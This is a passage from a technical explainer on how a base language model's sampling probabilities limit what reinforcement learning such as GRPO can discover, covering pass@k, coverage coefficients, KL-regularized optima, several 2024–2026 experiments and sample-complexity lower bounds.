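# How the Base Model Limits What Reinforcement Learning Can Find in Language Models

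## Sampling, reward and coverage: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, write working code or prove theorems. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for this later stage. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

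Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write correct answers for the model to copy, which is much of its appeal. But it scores only answers that the model itself produces, so if the pretrained model almost never produces a certain kind of answer, training can rarely reinforce it. Researchers disagree about how tight this limit is in practice. Here, the *base model* means the model from which reinforcement learning starts. It usually comes straight from pretraining, though developers sometimes fine-tune it on worked examples first.

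### A response and its probability

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until an end marker or a length limit stops it. The probability of a whole response y = (y_1, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product:

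π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as one action. It uses π_ref for the base model's policy, while other papers use π_base.

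These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. If every token of a 500-token response has probability 0.99, the response has a probability of about 0.7%. At 0.9 per token, it is about 10⁻²³. Any particular long proof is therefore unlikely, and a model can solve problems only because most problems have a huge number of acceptable responses, differing in wording or in the order of steps, whose probabilities add up. The useful quantity is their total, p, which is the chance that a single sampled response to a given problem is correct. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines access to a solution this way for each question, because a benchmark records only whether some response was right.

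### The training loop and its two kinds of score

In each training step, the software samples several responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy, obtains a score for each response, and adjusts the network's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable and the others less probable. It then samples again from the changed policy. The aim is to maximize the average score over prompts and sampled responses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that the popular algorithms learn only from responses that the current model generates.

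The responses to one prompt in one step form a *rollout group*, which is small. Yue and colleagues used eight responses per prompt in their comparison of algorithms. For a problem with p = 0.01, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a correct response, so a long run can find some. For a problem with p = 0.00001, only about one group in 12,500 contains one.

A score that comes from an automatic check is called a *verifiable reward*. The software compares the final answer with a known one, runs a program against unit tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker, and the response earns 1 or 0. These checks are easy to repeat but imperfect, so a model's measured p depends on the checker as well as the model. Comparing only final answers gives full marks to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Differences in format can also distort the count. On one set of dice puzzles, Wu and colleagues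 found base-model answers in a different fraction notation from the checker's, so they had to convert between the two to count successes fairly.

Many tasks have no such check. Unit tests can't measure whether a summary is fair or a refusal is tactful, for example. For these tasks, developers use a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good a response is. People or another AI system judge a collection of responses, often by picking the better of two. Developers then fit the reward model so that its scores r(x, y) reproduce those judgments. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a judge prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reinforcement learning then uses r as the score.

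In their theory, Foster and colleagues treat both verifiers and human labellers as a "reward oracle" that returns a score for any response submitted to it. A reward model isn't quite such an oracle. Unit tests can test a program nobody has seen before by running it, whereas a reward model scores an unfamiliar response by extrapolating from the judgements in its training data.

Even on familiar kinds of problem, a model's samples can include a correct answer far more often than a selection method picks one out. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When a reward model or a majority vote was used to pick the answer, the largest improvement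 in the share solved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the standard measure of what a model can produce, as distinct from what it usually produces. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the metric from earlier work on program synthesis and used it for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The probability p that a single sample is correct can vary widely between problems. It was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three problems that the paper shows from its benchmark.

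For a single problem the formula is short. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The values below show what this means for a fairly hard problem and a very hard one.

| Chance p that one sample is correct | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 63.4% | practically 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

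With one attempt, the model will probably fail both problems. With a hundred, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem with p = 0.01 at least once, but only a 0.1% chance of solving the other. With ten thousand, it is almost certain to solve the first but still has a 90% chance of failing the second. As a rule of thumb, 1/p samples give a 63% chance of at least one success and 3/p samples give 95%, so a 95% chance takes 300 samples for the first problem and 300,000 for the second.

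*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k would be redundant on a benchmark with one problem, since pass@1 already determines the whole curve. With two problems, pass@k is an average, and models with the same pass@1 can have different curves. A model that always solves one problem and never the other scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each with probability 0.5 per sample also starts at 50%, but reaches 99.9% by k = 10.

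In practice nobody knows p, and it is tempting to estimate it from the samples and put the estimate into the formula. Chen, Tworek and their co-authors showed that this gives a biased answer. A tiny case makes the bias visible. Let p be 0.5 and draw two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The estimate of p is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, the formula turns these into 0, 0.75 and 1, and the average is 0.625. Their remedy is to draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

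1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the fraction of all possible groups of k samples that contain a correct one, and in the example above it averages to exactly 0.75.

### The coverage coefficient

Pass@k describes what sampling finds. Theorists want a number for how far the base model is from the policy that training is supposed to reach, and the usual choice is the *coverage coefficient*:

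C_cov(π*) = sup over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π* is the target policy, and "sup" (supremum) is the largest value when the set of responses is finite. In Foster and colleagues' version, π* is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for differing from the base model.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the good one is C.

| Response | Base model π_ref | Target π* | Ratio |
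|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 |

The coverage coefficient is 90. Foster and colleagues informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. That is close to the 100 samples it takes, on average, to draw C. If the base model's probability for C were 0.00001 instead, the coefficient would be 90,000.

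The coverage coefficient can be linked exactly to pass@k. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, and the target policy keeps the base model's correct responses in their original proportions and drops everything else. Wu and colleagues prove that, among policies that are always correct and use only responses the base model can produce, this one is closest to the base model in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the target policy makes each correct response 1/p times as likely. The coefficient is therefore 100 when p = 0.01 and 100,000 when p = 0.00001. With several prompts, the one with the lowest p determines the coefficient.

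That last property is also a weakness. If we add a fourth response that the target policy produces once in a thousand times and the base model once in a billion, the coefficient jumps to a million, although 99.9% of what the target policy produces is still easy to find. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single worst ratio with a *coverage profile*, which gives, for each N, the share of the target policy's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target policy. In the three-response example, the profile is 0.90 at N = 50 and zero at N = 100. The paper proves that the profile governs how well one can do with a budget of about N samples by keeping the best one.

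"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Brown and colleagues use it for the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is pass@k. In the theoretical work, it means how much probability the base model puts on good responses, whether or not anyone has sampled them.

### Zero and negligible probability

The claim that a base model "cannot" produce some response is almost always false if taken literally. The exponential function in the softmax is positive for every finite number, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite response. A token whose z is 20 below that of the leading token is about two billionths as likely. A token's probability is exactly zero only when a sampling rule excludes it. For example, the common top-p rule with p set at 0.95 (a different p from the one above) keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 95%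 of the probability and discards the rest.

With unlimited samples, any softmax model would therefore solve every problem, as Brown and colleagues observe. Yue and colleagues add that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. With uniform draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 100-token answer would take around 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. In practice, a correct response must be probable enough to appear within an affordable sampling budget.

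Brown and colleagues observed both outcomes in their experiments. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. No model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the same problems in 10,000 samples. But on mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in pretraining.

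Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples contain no success, one can be 95% confident only that the success probability p is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. Such a problem might have p = 0.0001 or p = 10⁻³⁰, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. This difference matters greatly for training, because a much larger run would find correct responses at the first rate but never at the second, even though the second is also above zero.

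The first of three questions is whether reinforcement learning stays within what the base model already samples at a realistic budget. Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current methods do, but other experiments only partly support this.

A developer can widen the range of responses by raising the randomness of sampling, changing the prompts, or adding some form of search. Foster and colleagues distinguish *passive exploration*, which learns from whatever the current policy produces, from *active exploration*, which seeks out responses whose scores would be informative.

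The third concerns reward models. The optimized policy may come to produce a set of responses for which the reward model has few or no labels. Such a set is a *reward-model coverage gap*, and the reward model's scores for it may be badly wrong. Sampling fresh responses, having people judge them and refitting the reward model can correct these scores, but only if the samples include responses from the gap. If the sampling policy produces such responses with probability 0.00001, a batch of 10,000 samples will contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

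## Why training reinforces only the responses it samples

Many developers now train on verifiable rewards with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or with a close variant. GRPO compares each response only with the others in its rollout group, so one update is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic shows where the limit comes from.

### One GRPO update

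Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break the update into four steps. The software samples G responses y_1, …, y_G to a prompt x, and scores each one to get rewards r_1, …, r_G. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*:

A_g = (r_g − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, it changes the network's weights θ:

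Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ_g A_g · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_g|x)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇_θ log π_θ(y_g|x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of y_g fastest. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

In a group of eight responses with one correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four correct responses, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If the softmax scores z are the adjustable quantities, then at a position where the model wrote token i, the update changes z_i in proportion to A·(1 − P_i) and the score of every other token j in proportion to −A·P_j, where A is the response's advantage. A positive advantage raises the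 probability of the written token and lowers the combined probability of the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. The advantages are also 0 when all eight are correct. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calls a group active if it contains both correct and incorrect responses, and only active groups contribute to the update. If a single response is correct with probability 0.001, about one group of eight in 125 contains a correct response. If the probability is 0.000001, only about one in 125,000 does, so the developer pays to generate about 125,000 groups for each one that contributes to the update.

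A reward model rarely gives eight responses exactly the same score, so a group almost always produces an update, even when all eight responses are bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to practically the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. But the update still reinforces only responses in the group, and the score the reward model would give any other response has no direct effect.

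### Average behaviour and actual runs

Theorists often replace the sampled update with its average over all possible groups, which turns training into a smooth differential equation. Suppose that a prompt has one rewarded response with probability p, and that a single adjustable number sets p through the softmax. The plain gradient of the average reward then gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because a rare response contributes little to the average gradient. The other appears because, when p is small, the softmax turns a change in z into only a small change in probability. Rad and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a 0-or-1 reward, changes the right-hand side to p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2). They compare this with the *replicator equation* from evolutionary theory, in which a type grows in proportion to its share and its advantage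 over the average. For one rewarded response, the replicator equation is dp/dt = p(1 − p).

Integrating the three equations gives the time needed to raise p to one half, in units where η = 1.

| Starting p | Plain softmax gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 13.8 |

For small p, these times grow as 1/p, 1/√p and log(1/p). Under the replicator equation, a response a thousand times rarer can take only twice as long to learn, which makes the coverage problem look minor.

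In an average over responses, a correct response with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled contributes a millionth of a success at every step. But an actual run doesn't reinforce that response until the model samples it. If its probability is p, this takes 1/p samples on average, whichever equation describes the learning afterwards, so a finite run may end before the first success.

Small groups also cancel most of the gain from dividing by the standard deviation. The 2,000 in the table applies to groups large enough for their standard deviation to reflect p. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65 however unlikely it was. For small p, the average growth is therefore only 2.65 times that of the plain gradient, and the time goes from 2,000 back up to about 380,000.

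### What a KL penalty allows

Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from the base model. For one prompt, the software then tries to maximize

Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The second part is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the base model, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The best policy has a simple form. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

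Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the correct responses to a prompt have a total base probability of 0.000001, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1. Then exp(1/β) = exp(10) ≈ 22,026, and the optimal policy answers correctly with probability

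0.022026 / (0.999999 + 0.022026) ≈ 2.2%

With this penalty, training can multiply the probability of success by more than 20,000, but the best possible policy still succeeds only about 2% of the time. That limit depends heavily on β. It is about 0.0003% at β = 1 and 99.999% at β = 0.04, a value that DeepSeek used for GRPO. Some recipes drop the penalty. With a weak penalty or none, the objective permits near-perfect performance from a starting success rate of one in a million, and the obstacle is finding the first successes.

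Wu and colleagues also prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, this optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the correct responses keep their relative proportions. They show too that its pass@k is never below the base model's for any k. If a trained model does worse than its base model at large k, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as small groups or weights shared across prompts.

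### The support-preservation argument

The *support* of a distribution is the set of responses with probability above zero. In the formula for π\*, a response with π_ref(y) = 0 also has π\*(y) = 0. A similar argument applies to training. A response with probability zero never appears in a group, so it never earns a reward and never gains probability. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their equations, in which a success probability of zero stays at zero. *On the Limits of RLVR* (2025) claims a proof that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, predominantly preserves the base model's support. Wu and colleagues have dropped their own support-preservation theorem from the current version of their paper.

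Wu and colleagues reasonably dropped the theorem that training cannot leave the base model's support, because it rules out almost nothing. An ordinary softmax gives every finite response a nonzero probability, so the support contains all of them before training begins. They now use a practical probability threshold instead, and they show that the exact optimum can raise the probability of answering a question correctly from below that threshold to above it.

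A truncation rule such as top-p gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero during sampling, but this may not be permanent. When a common token receives a negative advantage, the update raises the scores of the other tokens, including those the rule excluded. An excluded token can then rise past the cutoff and become available at the next step.

Training can also raise the probability of a response that was never sampled, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, and an update on one prompt changes those weights. The argument leaves out this effect by treating each response's probability as something that only samples of that response can change.

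The KL formula also assumes a fixed reference model, but some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. In the example above, the optimum at β = 0.1 was a 2.2% success rate. If training reached that optimum and the developer made the resulting policy the new reference, the odds of success could grow by another factor of 22,026, and the next optimum would be 99.8%.

A response too rare to be sampled within a run's budget gets no direct reinforcement. Whether it becomes more likely anyway depends on how the rest of the training changes the shared weights. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by controlling the response's starting probability.

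### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to make four of Alibaba's open Qwen models produce one exact movie quote about life and a box of chocolates. They used each base model unmodified and also prepared two altered versions of it. They fine-tuned one on a mixture of 20% target quote and 80% other quotes, which made the target more likely, and trained the other against the target so that it almost never produced the quote. They then trained all three versions using reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which was zero unless the response contained the whole quote.

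The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quote, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

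The starting probability predicts the outcome far better than model size does. The largest model learned nothing when trained from its unmodified state, but performed perfectly once fine-tuning had raised its starting probability. The unmodified Qwen2-7B began improving only after about 40 steps, which is consistent with it needing that long to sample enough successes.

The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose twentyfold during training, from 0.48% to 10.0%, and might have risen further in a longer run. This doesn't quite support Clay and colleagues' description of the model as a complete failure, or their claim of a strict threshold. The entries of 0.00% don't prove a zero probability either, because no successes in 10,000 samples is compatible with a probability of up to about 0.03%.

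They also replaced the sparse reward with a dense one, which gives partial credit. For the quote, this credit depended on how many single-character edits separated the response from the target. Eight wrong responses then have different scores, so the group is active even without a full success. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% this way. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a larger model awarded credit for five steps of the solution. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 samples before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% with the dense one.

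Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. But where this worked, the base model already succeeded in 0.48% or 3.9% of attempts. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quote, stayed at 0% with the dense reward too. The version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained away from the right answer to the AIME problem also stayed at 0%. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, which they read as relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most that a response could earn without the correct answer, and a well-known near miss, 118 instead of 117, earned that much by itself. With partial credit, the model doesn't have to sample a whole solution before it can start learning, but it still has to sample each improvement along the way.

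### Counting groups that contain a success

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) also controlled the pretraining. They trained small language models, mostly with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. The key normally opens the chest in 80% of attempts. In 5% of games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. With one attempt left, switching to the hammer is better once the chance that the lock has changed exceeds 44%. After two failures with the key, that chance is 57%.

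The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed a switch at the right moment by mixing games from two players, one who switches sensibly and one who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times. After two failures, the switch rate ranged from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. They then ran GRPO for 102,400 attempts per run, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

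Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. When the games showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs learned it on more than half of the obstacles. When the games showed it in one of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training made the coverage problem worse, because the key still earned rewards in most games and reinforcing it reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

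Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked for a number that would predict take-off before training. Let q_i be the base model's chance of switching in time and winning on problem i, N the group size and r the number of times each problem appears. The expected number of groups with at least one such win is

D = Σ_i r · [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

They fitted a curve to 400 runs that started from base models:

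P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

About 35 expected successful groups give even odds, 10 give odds of one in ten, and 80 give nine in ten.

The number of groups with at least one win predicts whether a run takes off much better than the number of winning attempts does, because a second win in the same group adds little. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, although both used 102,400 attempts. With groups of 256, those attempts cover only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them, so a run can have at most about 20 successful groups on average. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, all 10 runs took off. This also used eight times as many attempts, but spreading a fixed set of 1,600 problems over four times as many steps made no difference, so extra steps alone don't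 explain the improvement.

The budget also explains the apparent wall at one in 232. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs at that level took off, close to the 15.1 that the curve predicts. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 400 runs used to fit the curve apparently include these 20. The count of groups has stronger support, since it predicted outcomes better than the other counts in all 13 training recipes the researchers tried, across 910 runs and models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters.

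The number 35 is specific to this small setup. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it, and nobody has measured it for a large pretrained model. If it did hold for one, then with groups of eight and a fixed success probability p, reaching even odds would take about 4,400 groups at p = 0.001 and 4.4 million at p = 0.000001.

However, the probability changes during training. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine obstacles, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of switching from its successes on the other obstacles. The count therefore has to include every problem from which the model can learn the same skill.

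### Rare correct responses in successful groups

A prompt can produce plenty of successes and still lose some of its correct responses. Suppose the model answers correctly with total probability μ, and let τ be the probability of some rarer kind of correct response, such as an unusual proof. Plyusov and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of N responses is active but contains none of this rarer kind:

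(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare kind. The other two terms exclude groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the result is 49% at N = 2, 92% at N = 8, 72% at N = 32 and 8% at N = 256. Very small groups are often inactive and very large ones usually include the rare response, so the risk is highest at the middle sizes that are practical for developers.

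A single update can make a correct response less likely if the group doesn't include it. Suppose a common correct response has probability 74%, a rare correct one 1% and a wrong one 25%, and a group of eight contains six copies of the common response and two of the wrong one. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, respectively. With separate softmax scores for the three responses and η = 1, the common response rises to 87%, the wrong one falls to 12%, and the rare correct one falls to 0.76%. The rare response's score doesn't change, but its probability falls because the common response gains so much and the probabilities must sum to one.

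Plyusov and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified policy, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. These are the average results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
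| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With ordinary GRPO, pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, while pass@1 rises steadily. The formula suggests such a minimum but can't predict where it falls in a real model, because μ and τ differ between prompts and change during training. Crowding out within a prompt can't fully explain the drop in pass@k. In maze puzzles with only one correct path each, pass@k also fell during training, so the model must have stopped solving some problems within k attempts, as well as losing alternative solutions to others.

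The remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − c/N)^γ, where c is the number of correct responses, N is the group size, and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven successes out of eight then counts about a third as much as before, while a group with one success keeps almost all its weight. At a group size of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra sampling, almost exactly matching the untrained model. For a group with no successes, the factor is one, but the advantages are still zero.

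## How base-model coverage sets the cost of finding a good response

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that contains no successes, but a better algorithm might choose more promising responses to try or learn from the failures. Foster and colleagues looked for a limit that applies to every algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it.

### Counting samples and labels separately

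In this framework, a learning algorithm, or "learner", can draw a response to a prompt from a *sampling oracle*, and it can submit a response to the reward oracle and receive a reward. T_comp is the number of responses the learner draws, and T_data is the number of rewards it requests. A learner may draw a thousand responses and request rewards for only two, which helps when rewards come from a person or a slow proof checker.

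The sampling oracle has two versions. The weak oracle samples only from the base model. The strong oracle can sample from any policy the learner might produce, without the learner having to train it first. The following lower bound holds even with the strong oracle.

The policies are *linear softmax policies*. Each response y to a prompt x has a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and the learner adjusts a list of d weights θ:

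π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β) / Z_θ(x)

Here ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of each weight times its matching feature, and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. With all weights at zero, the policy is the base model. Raising a weight favours every response that has more of the matching feature. Training this policy is roughly like freezing a network and training only its last layer. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ\*, then π_θ\* is the KL-regularized optimum from the previous section. The learner sees a response's features only after drawing that response.

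### One hidden response

Suppose there are Y possible responses, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm works on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most C. Theorem 2.1 of Foster and colleagues then gives a minimum cost. On some of these problems, the algorithm must either request at least Y/8 rewards or draw at least a constant times

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

responses. For text, Y is astronomically large, so requesting Y/8 rewards is hopeless. The term with 1/(2β) is there because the KL penalty limits the coverage coefficient, which can never exceed exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1.

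The proof uses a single prompt. The base model nearly always gives the same response, called the null response, and gives a hidden response y\* with a small probability p. Only y\* earns a reward. The features of y\* are θ\*, a random direction in d dimensions, and every other response has features of zero.

When β = 0.04, d = 15,625 and C = 100,000, both exponential terms are about 268,000. C is therefore the smallest of the three, and the construction sets p to 0.00001. The learner can guess y\* and submit it for a reward, but each guess is right with probability 1/(Y − 1). It can also find y\* by sampling from the base model, which takes about 100,000 draws.

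With the strong oracle, it can instead try different weights θ to find one that makes y\* likely. The odds of drawing y\* grow by a factor of exp(⟨θ, θ\*⟩/β), so even odds require ⟨θ, θ\*⟩ to be about 0.46. For weight vectors of length 1, ⟨θ, θ\*⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them. In 15,625 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.008. The probability that the cosine exceeds 0.04 is less than four in a million, and even a cosine of 0.04 would raise the probability of y\* only to 0.000027. Guessing weights is therefore no better than sampling from the base model.

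Foster and colleagues show that the learner needs many samples even if it adapts its guesses as it goes. They compare the real run with a dummy run in which every sample is the null response and every reward is zero. The policy from the dummy run can't depend on which response is y\*, so it will almost certainly miss y\*. In the example, the best policy has a regularized reward of 0.54, and missing y\* loses nearly all of it. The real run is identical to the dummy run until some query reveals y\*. Each sample does so with a probability of only about p, so the two runs are unlikely to differ until the learner has drawn on the order of 1/p samples.

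This worst-case bound assumes that failures contain no information. Every wrong response in the construction looks the same and earns the same reward. The partial credit that Clay and colleagues gave for an almost correct quote would violate this assumption.

The framework's oracle also returns a response and its features without its log-probability, which developers can usually see. In the construction above, the null response's probability under π_θ depends on how strongly θ favours y\*, so exact log-probabilities at the base model and d other settings of the weights would be enough to work out θ\* without drawing y\*. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities could make lower bounds harder to prove and leave the question open.

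### Few labels but many samples

*Online DPO* fits this framework. In each round, it draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a reward for each, and refits the weights so that differences in log-probability, relative to the base model, match differences in reward. Every sample gets a label, so T_comp equals T_data. If both responses are the null response, their rewards are equal and every θ fits them perfectly, so the data don't move the policy toward y\*. Finding y\* by chance then takes around 100,000 labelled responses.

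The general bound for online DPO, which Foster and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, is

T_data ≳ min{ C_cov(π\*), exp(R_max/β) }

where R_max is the largest reward and ≳ hides constants and logarithms. The bound applies even when the number of features is small. Online DPO is passive exploration, and it pays the coverage coefficient in labels as well as in samples.

The same 2024 paper introduced *XPO*, which explores actively. Its bound is

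T_data ≲ d² · log(1/δ) / ε²

for a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient doesn't appear. A reward that depends on only d weights becomes predictable once the learner has labels for a sufficiently varied set of responses, and these labels also determine the rewards of responses nobody has sampled. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is one million, whether the coverage coefficient is a thousand or 10²⁰. At a thousand, plain sampling might well need fewer labels.

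XPO fits the observed rewards and adds a bonus for weights that make earlier samples from the base model less likely. On the hidden-response problem, it needs only a handful of labels. After a first round of null responses, XPO picks the weights that make the null response least likely. The only other response with any base probability is y\*, so those weights are θ\*, and the next draw from that policy is almost certainly y\*.

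However, finding those weights requires knowing Z_θ, which is a sum over all responses, including y\*, which the learner has never seen. A learner that can only sample would need about 100,000 draws to discover that y\* contributes to the sum. XPO's label count does not include the computation needed for this optimization. By Theorem 2.1, no algorithm in the framework can avoid that computation on every problem. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, does need few labels, and it uses a number of samples polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

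Needing fewer labels helps most when people judge the responses. A developer could generate 100,000 summaries and ask people to rate only a small, varied selection. When a quick unit test provides the reward, labeling already takes almost no work, and the developer still has to generate all the responses.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, on a whole distribution of prompts. The model also has fixed features, but it writes each response one token at a time, using a vocabulary of V tokens, and every response has length L. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0.

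They also assume that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token higher than every other token by at least a *margin* γ, at every position where the earlier tokens are correct. A larger margin makes the task easier. In the main analysis, the weights start at zero and the base model only supplies responses to learn from. Half of the exploratory samples come from the base model, and the other half consist of uniformly random tokens.

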